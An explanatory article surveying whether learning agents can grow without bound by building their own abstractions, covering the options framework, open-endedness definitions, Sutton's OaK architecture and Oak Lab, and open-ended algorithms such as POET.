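# Can learning agents improve without bound by building their own abstractions?

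## What self-built abstractions and open-ended growth are

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its later behaviour. Most such agents stop improving once they have mastered the tasks their designers gave them. Artificial intelligence researchers have long hoped that an agent could get past that point by inventing its own concepts and skills and building further ones from them, much as a mathematician proves a lemma and uses it in later proofs. Such an invention is called an abstraction, meaning a simplified description of states or behaviour that drops detail so that it applies in many situations. Some researchers expect this process to continue for as long as computing power allows. Others think that growth stops when the agent runs out of new problems, and a third group doubts that explicit abstractions contribute much.

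The dispute takes its terms for abstractions mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. Its terms for unbounded growth come from research on open-endedness, which developed within the study of artificial life and biological evolution.

### An agent in a building

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced most of the ideas below using the example of a robot in a building with four rooms. The rooms are arranged two by two, with a doorway in each shared wall and a floor of square tiles. This layout has remained a standard example.

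The robot's state is the tile it stands on. At each time step it takes a primitive action, the smallest kind of action available to it, which here is a move of one tile up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so a move works as intended with probability 2/3, and otherwise the robot slides in one of the other three directions. After each step the robot receives a number called a reward, which is 1 when it plugs in at a charging tile and 0 otherwise.

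A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. Its value function gives, for every state, the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and we ignore slips, then under the best policy the charging tile is worth 1, its neighbours are worth 0.9, and a tile ten steps away is worth about 0.35. A robot that knows these values and where its moves lead can act well by always picking the move with the best expected outcome.

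It could learn the numbers by driving around, or it could plan, which means computing them from a model. A model of the primitive actions gives the expected reward and the probability of each next state for every pair of state and action. One simple planning method, value iteration, starts with a value of 1 at the charger and 0 everywhere else, then sweeps repeatedly over the whole floor. For each tile, the planner adds the immediate reward of each action to the discounted value of wherever that action leads, and keeps the largest result. Positive values spread by only one tile per sweep, so after two sweeps most of the building still has a value of zero.

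### Options and their models

An option is a course of action that can last for more than one step. Sutton and colleagues define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states in which the agent may start the option, π is the policy that picks primitive actions while the option runs, and β gives the probability that the option stops when the agent arrives in a given state. When the option ends, the agent chooses again. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) still use this triple in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field.

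"Go to the east door" fits the definition. The agent may start it on any tile of the room or in the room's other doorway. Its policy follows a shortest path to the east door while avoiding the other doorway. Its stopping probability is 0 inside the room and 1 outside, with doorways counted as outside. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) traces one run of a similar option, which takes the agent from the corner of a room to a doorway in seven moves. A flat agent, which chooses only among primitive actions, has to make seven decisions along that path, while an agent with the option makes one. Primitive actions also count as options that always last one step, so an agent can choose among both kinds.

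To plan with an option, the agent needs to predict where the option will leave it and what it will collect on the way. That prediction is the option model, and it has two parts. For an option o that starts in state s and runs for k steps, where k may vary from run to run, they are:

reward part: r(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

state part: p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ · Pr(o ends in s′ after k steps)

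The state part combines the probability of reaching a state with a discount for the delay. Suppose the door is seven steps away and the robot never slips. The robot is certain to reach the doorway, but the state part for it is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, because of the delay. If half the runs take seven steps and half take nine, the figure drops to about 0.43. If the charger is two tiles beyond the doorway, the doorway is worth 0.81. For the seven-step trip, the option model multiplies 0.48 by 0.81 to get about 0.39 in one calculation, the same value a planner would get by counting nine single steps back from the charger.

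Sutton and colleagues gave their planner eight such options, two for each room, with accurate models of them. When the goal was in a doorway, the planner valued every tile in the two adjoining rooms in one sweep and covered the rest of the building in a second, because it could plan room by room instead of tile by tile. This case favoured the options, since some of them end exactly at the goal. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the options alone could not solve the task because they lead only to doorways. With primitive actions added back, values spread outwards from the goal one tile at a time until they reached a doorway, then spread room by room. By the fourth sweep they were close to correct everywhere, whereas primitive actions alone would have covered only the tiles within three steps of the goal.

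Options could help more in larger problems. Klissarov and colleagues point out that they may reduce hundreds of primitive steps to a handful of decisions. A planner then applies its model fewer times to look equally far ahead, so fewer of the model's errors accumulate. These gains require good options. In the four-room experiments, the researchers wrote the options by hand. Constructing them by algorithm, which is called option discovery, is much harder.

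### States, time and stored programs

An option is an abstraction over time that shortens the sequence of decisions without changing the set of states. A state abstraction simplifies the set of states. Abel defines it as a function φ that maps each true state to an abstract state, usually with many true states sharing one abstract state. His example is a wide hallway with the exit at the far end. If the hallway is N tiles wide and M tiles long, the agent has N × M states, but its sideways position doesn't affect the best action. Keeping only the distance along the hall leaves M states.

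The saving holds only while the discarded detail stays irrelevant. If the exit moves to the left-hand wall, the same φ discards the information the agent needs most. If a good policy cannot be expressed in terms of the abstract states, the agent cannot learn it, however long it trains.

The two kinds of abstraction also differ in what they guarantee for planning. An agent that plans with accurate option models is guaranteed to achieve the value it planned for, though this may fall short of the best value that primitive actions allow. Sutton and colleagues note that planning over merged states generally carries no such guarantee, even when the models are accurate. The two kinds do combine well. If an agent replaces each tile with its room number and each step with "go to the door", the building becomes a map with a few places and a few moves between them.

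A skill library is a store of procedures, programs or lemmas that an agent writes and can retrieve later. The term is now common in work on agents built on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such agents, describes a stored skill as having four components. Three closely match the parts of an option: a condition for when the skill applies, a policy, and a condition for when it has finished. The fourth is a callable interface, with a name, a list of inputs and a description of what it returns. The policy may be a learned controller, a Python function or a page of written instructions.

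*Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) defines a skill library as a set of reusable skills, each with a name and a one-line description. The agent loads these names and descriptions when it starts and opens a skill's full instructions only when it needs them. The paper's example library holds 196 skills. The robot's library might contain a program called "go to door" that takes a room and a door as inputs, along with "recharge" and "fetch parcel".

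Options and stored skills are similar enough that people often discuss them together, and Klissarov and colleagues compare options to the functions and subroutines of a programming language. But none of a skill's four components corresponds to an option model. A planner with an option model can compute the value of "go to the door" from the robot's current tile, while an agent with a skill library has to judge a skill by its label or run the program to find out. The agent also has to retrieve the right skill at the right moment, or the skill is no use.

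### What "open-ended" means

None of these definitions requires growth, so an agent could build eight options and stop. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, is the most widely discussed attempt to define growth that never stops. Under its definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer when the things it produces stay both novel and learnable to that observer.

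The things produced, which they call artifacts, can be anything that comes in a sequence: policies, proofs, aircraft designs, or a robot's options. The observer watches the artifacts up to time t and forms a statistical model of what will come later. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error that this model makes about the artifact that appears at a later time T. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

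Suppose an observer's knowledge is frozen at any given moment. For every future artifact, however strange, the system must eventually produce a later one that this observer would find even harder to predict. Not every artifact has to be stranger than the one before it.

The system is learnable if

for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact stays fixed, and the observer predicts it better the more of the earlier history it has seen. Read strictly, this requires every additional artifact in that history to improve the prediction a little. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is hard for any real system to meet, and suggest a weaker version in which more history only rarely makes the prediction worse.

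Their informal example is a student who follows the papers of a research laboratory. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder, so the work is novel. Reading the earlier papers helps with the later ones, so the work is also learnable.

Novelty and learnability are both necessary, as the example of a noisy television shows. If the television displays only random static, an observer gradually learns the statistics of the static, so the television is learnable for a while. But every frame comes from the same distribution, and a frozen model does no worse on the ten-thousandth frame than on the hundredth. Once the observer has learned the distribution, only irreducible chance is left, and novelty fails. If someone instead keeps switching to new channels, each with an arbitrary distribution unrelated to the previous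 ones, every switch may bring a surprise. But watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so learnability fails. A definition that required only endless surprise would count this second television as open-ended.

### Who is watching, and for how long

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn from them. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them perfectly and is never surprised. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both novel and learnable. The observer's measure of error also determines which features count, just as a research student studies a paper's method and ignores its font. To prevent people from calling anything open-ended, the definition requires this measure to be fixed in advance, without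 knowledge of the system. A claim that a system is open-ended can be tested once the observer is specified.

Observers also have limited time. If the two conditions hold only for artifacts that appear before some horizon τ, the system is finitely open-ended with that horizon. If they hold however large τ is, it is infinitely open-ended. The game-playing agent AdA, for example, stayed novel for about a month of training by the authors' estimate. The robot in its four rooms would stop being novel much sooner, because the number of ways to cross a room is limited. In practice most systems fall between the extremes, and *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which borrows the novelty condition, describes a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

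Either novelty or learnability can fail first. Someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles in a sensible order may find them novel and learnable for years. In a narrow field, the articles eventually run out and novelty ends. In a broad field, the reader's memory fills up first. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is can't learn the chain rule, so learnability ends even though many articles remain unread. A claim of infinite open-endedness is therefore as much about the observer's capacity to keep learning as about the system's capacity to keep producing new things.

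### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that an agent could grow without bound by building its own abstractions can mean that it keeps producing new abstractions, that it keeps becoming more capable, or that the abstractions make it more capable. People routinely offer evidence for one of these as evidence for another.

An agent that never stops learning may still stop producing new abstractions, because it may cycle forever among the same few strategies, as Hughes and colleagues observe. We can use their definition of open-endedness to test whether production continues, with the agent's options or programs as the artifacts. But an agent can pass this test without getting better at anything. A robot could keep inventing ever more elaborate routes to the same door, each surprising but easier to anticipate for someone who had followed the series.

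In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that novelty and learnability do not indicate whether an agent is improving. They propose tracking useful information instead. Their setting is the bandit, a problem with no states in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a noisy reward. They ask for the minimum an agent must know about its environment to reach any given level of expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this required knowledge grow in proportion to time, which is quite different from what Hughes and colleagues mean by the term.

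Most textbook bandits fail the test. With eight buttons to choose from, three bits of information are enough to identify the best one, and an agent that went on to measure the payoffs to a thousand decimal places would be no more capable. Zhu and Van Roy also construct a bandit that passes. Each action sets a finite number of switches in an infinite row, and most switches do harm, so the agent gains by finding out which ones help, and there are always more to investigate. A variant with bounded rewards, each either 0 or 1, also passes, because each further step towards the maximum still takes new knowledge. These results show that continuing to learn and continuing to improve are mathematically distinct, but they concern very simple environments and do not automatically carry over to robots or language models.

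An agent's skill and its list of options can grow together without the options causing the improvement. Suppose the robot's delivery times fall year after year while its list of options lengthens. The options may have shortened its planning, or its owners may have fitted a faster processor, and the planner may use only three of its ten thousand options. The list and the skill would grow in both cases, and only a comparison with a flat agent that had the same experience and computing power could distinguish them.

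The theory of options limits what such a comparison could show. Sutton and colleagues point out that adding options to a problem leaves its optimal value unchanged, because primitive actions can produce any behaviour that options can. Options therefore cannot improve the best performance the robot could achieve in principle, so any benefit must come from reaching good behaviour with less experience or less computation. In a building too large to search tile by tile, that saving may determine whether the robot ever finds the charger.

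Skill libraries offer a hint that agents can build new abstractions, in the form of skills, without benefiting from them. Jiang and colleagues report that on a benchmark called SkillsBench, curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents generated themselves lowered them by 1.3 points. The 1.3-point drop is small enough to count as no effect, and it describes agents of early 2026.

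## The view that self-built abstractions can compound until computing power runs out

Richard Sutton, first author of the 1999 paper on options, thinks an agent could keep building abstractions out of earlier ones until it runs short of computing power. Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning. Since 2025 he has promoted a design for such an agent called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would invent features of its situation, set itself the task of bringing each one about, learn what its solutions lead to, and plan with that knowledge. It would then make new features out of the ones that proved useful.

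Much of the design follows from Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", in which he argued that methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning, eventually beat methods that depend on what researchers already know. He gave computer vision as an example in a lecture at MIT, covered in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Vision systems that learned how to process images did better than systems with hand-programmed steps such as finding edges. Sutton wants to extend the lesson to concepts in general, so his agent would start with nothing specific to any world and discover its own concepts.

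### A world too big to prepare for

The argument starts from the big world hypothesis, which says that on many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy or its value function. This definition is from Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's, and appears in *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's notice for his seminar on the hypothesis. Size here means how much an agent would have to store and compute to act perfectly.

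The robot's four-room world is small enough for it to store a value for every tile. In a hospital, its best next move might depend on whether a nurse is about to open a door, how worn its wheels are and where a visitor means to go, and no table of values could cover all that. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton argues that the presence of many other agents is enough to make the world far more complex than any one of them. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems could not model each other.

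An agent in this position has to approximate, and an approximation that works well in one part of the world may work badly in another. The hospital robot might do best with a detailed picture of its current ward and a crude picture of the rest, redrawing both whenever it changes wards. Sutton infers that an agent must keep learning as long as it acts. He says it must also keep learning abstractions, because the right ones depend on the world the agent finds itself in and nobody can list them in advance. Javed gives the example of elite athletes, who coin private terms for small details of technique and sometimes rely on distinctions they have no words for.

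Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulators and then adapt the result to real roads. Javed replied that large teams of engineers build those simulators, then find and fix the places where they differ from reality. He would rather have the agent learn its own simulator and correct it from experience. His reply implies that people can supply a great deal when a problem is worth the cost. The big world is therefore a reason to want agents that form their own abstractions, particularly for problems no team of engineers will take on, but it doesn't show that every capable agent must form its own.

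*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the hypothesis mathematically. Reinforcement learning normally treats the agent and its environment as separate, so a designer can always imagine an agent large enough to master the environment. Lewandowski and colleagues instead put the agent inside the environment. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell changes according to its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can run any computer program, including a learning agent. An agent running there occupies a finite patch of the grid, so the environment is always larger than the agent. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is in the same position as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many possible states.

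Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity. An agent scores well if its behaviour keeps getting more complex while staying predictable from its own past, which closely resembles Hughes and colleagues' pairing of novelty with learnability. In their experiments, Lewandowski and colleagues measure interactivity as the prediction error an agent avoids by continuing to learn, compared with a copy that has stopped. An agent that stops learning is therefore always suboptimal, but this is almost inevitable because the goal rewards only continued learning. An agent with an ordinary reward may not need to keep learning. For example, a robot in one corner of an infinite grid that only has to reach its charger can stop learning once it knows the route.

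In the experiments, deep nonlinear networks, which underlie nearly all modern AI, had difficulty sustaining their interactivity, while deep linear networks, which are much less expressive, did better as they grew. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that the agent must divide this capacity between making its behaviour more complex and predicting that behaviour.

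Because of that limit, endless learning does not guarantee endless growth. An agent of fixed size in a big world could spend its whole life replacing old approximations with new ones, always learning but never becoming more capable. Sutton therefore needs a mechanism by which what the agent learns accumulates, and he proposes OaK.

### The OaK loop

Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), an abstract for one of Sutton's talks, lists three special properties of the design. Every component learns continually. Each learned weight has its own step size, a number that controls how far the weight moves in response to an error, and the agent adjusts the step sizes from experience. The agent also keeps creating abstractions through a five-step progression, which the hospital robot can illustrate.

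1. Construct a feature. A feature is a number that the agent computes from its situation, such as 1 in a certain doorway and 0 elsewhere. The robot can combine existing features, so "in the doorway" and "carrying a parcel" might yield "in the doorway with a parcel".
2. Pose a subtask. The robot sets itself the problem of reaching a situation in which the feature is high.
3. Learn an option. The robot's solution to the subtask becomes a new option.
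4. Learn the option's model. The robot does this from its own experience.
5. Plan. The robot uses the model to work out what to do about its main task.

In the full design, all five run at once, along with ordinary learning about the main task. The agent also tracks how useful everything has been. It ranks its features, poses subtasks for those near the top, and discards whatever isn't useful enough to keep. At MIT, Sutton compared the process to play. He showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and suggested that the baby was setting itself problems, such as getting a toy to repeat a sound.

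The loop is meant to compound, so existing abstractions should make the next useful ones easier to find. The agent can build new features from old ones, and old options can make new subtasks easier to solve. Suppose the robot invents the feature "parcel delivered to the far ward". It would rarely make that happen by moving at random, and without a success it has nothing to learn from. But if it already has models of options that lead from door to door, it can plan a route in a few steps. It can then learn a model of the resulting delivery option and use it to plan a whole morning's deliveries.

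The same growth also makes it harder to choose which new features to build. A robot that only combined its features in pairs would have 4,950 candidates with 100 features and 499,500 with 1,000. For each candidate it pursues, the robot has to learn an option and a model, and it has one more possibility to consider while planning. So the loop can only compound if the agent is good at guessing which few of its possible features will matter.

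### What a subtask rewards

Researchers have worked out subtasks in more detail than any other part of OaK. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022) start from a weakness of earlier methods, which often trained an agent to reach some landmark by the shortest path, regardless of what happened on the way. A robot trained like that might learn to reach the door by driving down a flight of stairs. That option would be of little use to a planner designed to keep the robot intact.

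In a reward-respecting subtask, the agent keeps collecting the ordinary rewards of its main task, and receives a further value when it stops. For feature i, it looks for the policy and the stopping rule that maximise

E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ⁻¹zᵢ(sₖ)]

where

zᵢ(s) = v̂(s) + (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ) · xᵢ(s).

E and γ have the same meaning as before, and r₁ to rₖ are the rewards on the k steps before the option stops. The state in which it stops is sₖ, and zᵢ is the value of stopping there. The remaining symbols describe how the agent estimates value. It represents each state by a list of features, and xᵢ(s) is the level of feature i in state s. Its estimate of how good the state is for the main task, v̂(s), is a weighted sum of the features:

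v̂(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + …

Feature i has a current weight, wᵢ, and a bonus weight, w̄ᵢ, which is one of the highest values wᵢ has reached.

Suppose the doorway feature has a weight of 0.2 now but has been as high as 0.9. If the robot stops in the doorway, where the feature equals 1, it receives the doorway's estimated value plus a bonus of 0.7, so it practises reaching the doorway as though the doorway were about as valuable as it has ever been. Without the bonus, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task, and solving it would teach the robot little that it wasn't already learning.

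The formula also indicates that a feature deserves a subtask when its weight keeps changing. If the charger always stands behind the same door, the robot can learn that door's value once and never needs to plan about it again. If people keep moving the charger, the weight of each door rises and falls, and the robot can reuse the option it learned for a door when that door matters again. Sutton and colleagues assume that the option models stay accurate while the values change. They compare this to chess, where the rules are fixed and known but a player can only estimate the value of most positions.

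### The planning experiments

Their first test used a grid of two rooms with 72 squares and a single hallway square between them. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room and −1 for every step that ended in a grey patch between the start and the hallway. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the best route goes around the patch and has a discounted return of about 0.843 from the start.

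The researchers chose the hallway as the feature and set its bonus weight to 1. The agent's other value estimates were still zero when it learned the option, so it stood to gain 1 by stopping in the hallway. A single step on the grey patch would have cancelled nearly all of that gain, so the agent learned to go around it. A rival option, trained to reach the hallway in as few steps as possible, went straight through the patch. The agent learned its models from 50,000 random steps, though about 20,000 were enough for near-optimal planning.

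Sutton and colleagues compared the options by counting look-aheads, which are calculations of what one action or option would bring from one state. Every version of planning eventually found the best policy. Compared with using primitive actions alone, adding the reward-respecting option took far fewer look-aheads, while adding the shortest-path option took more. Any added option raises the number of look-aheads needed to update a state from four to five. The shortest-path option was rarely part of a good route, so it may not have saved enough look-aheads to make up for the extra ones.

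The bonus weight also mattered. With a weight of 10, planning was still fast. At 100, each step saved on the way to the hallway was worth nearly 1, so saving steps began to offset the penalties, and the agent learned something close to the shortest-path option. At 0.1, planning was fastest at the beginning but slower later. An agent that poses its own subtasks will have to set these weights itself. The proposed rule is to use a high past value of the feature's weight, but this experiment didn't test it because the researchers chose the bonus weights.

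A larger test used four rooms with the same slippery floor as in the 1999 example. The agent learned four reward-respecting options, one for each hallway, and the researchers compared them with three other sets of options:

- shortest-path options to the same four hallways
- eigenoptions, which an algorithm derives from the layout of the environment without regard to reward
- options from a method called option-critic, which adjusts randomly initialised options to increase reward on the main task

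Planning was fastest with reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with only primitive actions started more slowly than planning with eigenoptions, but then overtook it and finished slightly ahead of every set of options. Sutton and colleagues caution that this final lead may not be significant, because they measured the planner's own estimates of value, several of which ended above the highest possible value.

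Option-critic's last place is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. It learns mainly about states that a good policy visits, and its options reliably reached the goal. But the planner updated states chosen at random from the whole building, including many where the options behaved almost randomly. A planner that concentrated on likely states might have ranked the methods differently.

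These experiments give good evidence that reward-respecting options can speed up planning in a small world once someone has picked suitable features, but no evidence that abstractions compound. The researchers supplied the hallway features and ran the stages one after another. Every option chose among primitive moves, so no option used another. The count of look-aheads also leaves out the thousands of steps the agent spent learning its options and models. That learning would be worthwhile only over many later rounds of planning.

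### Which premises anyone has demonstrated

Laid out in order, Sutton's argument has seven premises, and their support is very uneven.

1. The world is too complex for any agent to model completely. The argument from other minds is strong, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version of it for agents that exist inside their environment.
2. An agent must therefore make its own abstractions while it runs. This is plausible for an agent that has to cope with unfamiliar situations, but it remains an argument, and simulators show how far prior human work can go.
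3. Given a useful feature, an agent can turn it into an option and a model that speed up planning. Researchers have demonstrated this in small gridworlds.
4. An agent can construct useful features from its earlier features, over and over. This is a hope.
5. An agent can learn throughout its life without losing old knowledge or the ability to acquire more. Sutton sees partial solutions and no reliable one.
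6. What the agent finds useful in planning can guide it to better features, so each round makes the next easier. This is a hope, and the claim of compounding depends on it.
7. Nothing except computing power will stop the process. This is also a hope, and nobody can test it until the loop runs.

Sutton acknowledges much of this. He told his MIT audience that OaK needs reliable continual learning, that researchers have needed it for forty years, and that "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he cannot show a large-scale example of OaK. He said conventional deep learning can fail catastrophically when it has to continue indefinitely, because the network either forgets or loses plasticity, its ability to learn new things. The Tech names generating new features from existing ones as the other unsolved technical problem.

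In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton was more confident and called forgetting "totally curable". His cure has two parts. The first is the separate step size for each weight. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change the few weights that need to change and preserve the rest of the agent's knowledge. The second is generating and testing features. Sutton thinks ordinary training is too slow to keep producing new complexity, because it only makes small changes in directions that already look helpful. He wants the agent to propose many new units at once and keep those that prove useful. An existing algorithm, continual backprop, does a simple version of this by adding newly randomised units throughout training. Sutton hopes to combine the two parts well within the next couple of years.

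Solving forgetting completely would still leave the problem of finding good features. An agent can build features from other features by generating random units that take existing units as inputs. But as the possible combinations multiply, a random unit becomes less likely to be useful, so something has to narrow the search. In OaK, evidence from planning is supposed to do that. In 2022 Sutton and colleagues wrote that the methods for judging how well planning is going were "yet to be invented", and no algorithm published since appears to use evidence from planning to guide the search for features.

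Sutton went further in the interview and said that no system in the field learns a model and then plans with it, though he conceded that someone might find an odd counterexample. His own gridworld experiments are such a counterexample. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovers for itself, which makes it much easier to defend.

Other researchers question whether anyone should design the loop by hand. The podcast TalkRL recorded several of them just after Sutton presented OaK at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in 2025. Jake Beck found it odd that Sutton warned against building in structure and then described so much of it. He and Alex Goldie argued that a system with memory, trained on enough tasks, would learn to plan and form skills without anyone specifying options or subtasks, and they pointed to language models as evidence that this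 approach works. Beck also saw a tension between Sutton's reliance on meta-learning, or learning how to learn, and his criticism of pretraining, because the more meta-learning an agent does before deployment, the closer it comes to pretraining.

Sutton can answer part of this. "The Bitter Lesson" argues against algorithms that stop improving with more computation, not against elaborate algorithms in general, and OaK contains no facts about any particular world. But choosing options, subtasks and models as the building blocks is still a human judgement about how minds work, and the history he cites against hand-made vision systems gives some reason to doubt that judgement.

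### Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab, which is devoted to these ideas. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that the lab is in Toronto and quotes Sutton calling current deep learning "weak and inefficient". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab wants to develop intelligence from an agent's experience instead of large data sets, and hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

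The founders are aiming for a trillion parameters on 20 watts. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton estimates that ordinary progress will make hardware a hundred times better in ten years, so an agent would have to run on about 2,000 watts today to run on 20 watts by then. He expects computation to be the only limit on growth, so an agent that uses less power for each abstraction could get further before reaching that limit.

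As of October 2026, Oak Lab appears to have published no results, and nobody else appears to have published an implementation of the full loop. Javed expects performance to get worse before it gets better as researchers move to the new methods, and he thinks the large AI companies cannot tolerate such a dip. He may be right, but then outsiders could learn very little from poor early results at Oak Lab, since a mistaken approach would probably produce them too.

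## The view that lasting growth needs a supply of new problems

Researchers in open-endedness expect an agent that builds its own abstractions to run out of problems before it reaches the limit set by computing power, which Sutton expects to be the only limit. Once the robot in the four-room building knows its way everywhere, further options will not make it better at anything. To keep improving, it would need stairs, locked doors or other robots to deal with.

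Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* that no amount of practice at a fixed task, such as winning at Go, will produce an intelligence that can also write poetry and invent mathematics. In their view, the environment has to change as well, and eventually so does the reward. Their model is natural evolution, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Evolution generates both problems, such as leaves high up in trees, and solutions, such as giraffes.

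### Four conditions for evolution that doesn't stall

The idea comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers build simulated worlds in which programs or creatures evolve. None of these worlds has matched what evolution has produced in nature. In *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros and Stanley (2014) asked what the worlds lacked and proposed four conditions.

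1. **Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimum standard before they can reproduce.** On Earth, the standard is growing a working reproductive system. This rules out worlds where anything can reproduce, since their populations can slide into trivial behaviour. It also rules out starting from random individuals, because none of them would qualify.
2. **New individuals must create new ways of meeting the standard.** Giraffes could not have evolved before trees. This rules out worlds where the ways to succeed are fixed at the start, including any list of tasks that a designer writes in advance.
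3. **Individuals must decide for themselves where and how they interact with the world.** This rules out systems that assign each individual its opportunities, because the designer would have to foresee opportunities that don't exist yet.
4. **The size and complexity of individuals must have no ceiling in principle.** This rules out any representation that cannot grow.

Soros and Stanley deliberately leave competition off the list. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will lead to further ones, so ranking individuals risks discarding the ancestors of something interesting. A minimum standard excludes trivial individuals without ranking the rest.

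They tested one condition, the creation of new opportunities, in a simulated world called Chromaria. Its coloured creatures reproduce only if they find and settle on a spot that matches their own colours. At first they can settle only on the world's coloured border, but settled creatures stay where they are, and later ones can settle on top of them. In the control runs, creatures could not sense each other, so no new spots opened up. After 50,000 reproductions, creatures in the normal runs had spread into new places and colours, but those in the control runs had not. In one version of the world, the creatures' paths varied about three times as much in the normal runs as in the controls, and in another, two and a half times as much.

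The result supports the condition only modestly, because a world where creatures cannot perceive each other is poorer in many ways, and 50,000 reproductions are too few to show that anything lasts. The other three conditions remained hypotheses. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) collects several rival lists of such conditions and notes that researchers keep having to refine them when new evidence arrives.

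For an agent that builds abstractions, the condition about new opportunities is the hardest to meet. A new skill has to make further problems possible. For example, an agent that learns to carry parcels can then try to stack them, and once it can stack them, it can try to reach a high shelf.

### How POET makes its own problems

POET is an algorithm that generates obstacle courses while it trains agents to cross them. The agents are simulated two-legged walkers in a 2D world of stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A small neural network turns each walker's 24 sensor readings into movements of its hips and knees. Walkers gain points for moving forward and lose 100 for falling. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

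1. **Start.** POET begins with one flat course and one untrained walker.
2. **Mutate.** When a walker scores 200 or more, its course may have offspring. POET makes them by randomly changing the course's settings, for example by raising the stumps a little.
3. **Filter.** POET tries out a walker on each new course and keeps the course only if the score falls between 50 and 300. Below 50 the course is probably too hard to learn from, and above 300 it is too easy. The most novel of the remaining courses get priority.
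4. **Train.** Each walker practises on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, tests many slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards the ones that scored well.
5. **Transfer.** At regular intervals POET tests walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.
6. **Retire.** When the list of active courses is full, POET drops the oldest.

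In POET, training on a harder course produced a better way to walk on flat ground. One walker had become stuck crossing the flat course on its knees, which was good enough there. A copy of it moved to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the standing walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349 with further practice. The kneeling walker reached 309 with the same amount of training.

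Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had invented and solved. On three of these courses, the best of five attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Walkers trained on a hand-made curriculum, which raised the difficulty step by step towards the target course, often solved the easiest class of courses but fell well short on the harder ones. POET solved no courses in the hardest class when the researchers switched off transfers.

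The training method was the same throughout, so the difference came from the problems and the movement of walkers between them. This is the best evidence that the supply of problems matters as much as the learner. But the comparison favours POET, because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. POET cannot aim at a course that someone else has chosen, and on such a course it might do no better than the hand-made curriculum.

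POET also ran out of new problems. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Enhanced POET* by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker produced so far and that POET later solved. The count for the original algorithm levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The algorithm built its courses from a short list of obstacle types with fixed shapes, and it had used up most of the possible variations.

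The enhanced version generates its terrain with a second neural network, which can grow and so produce ever finer and stranger landscapes. It also judges novelty more generally, by how a course ranks the walkers. For example, a high-stepping walker wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but may come first among tall stumps, so the first course with tall stumps changes the ranking and counts as new. With these changes, the count was still rising after 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly in the second half. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to learn.

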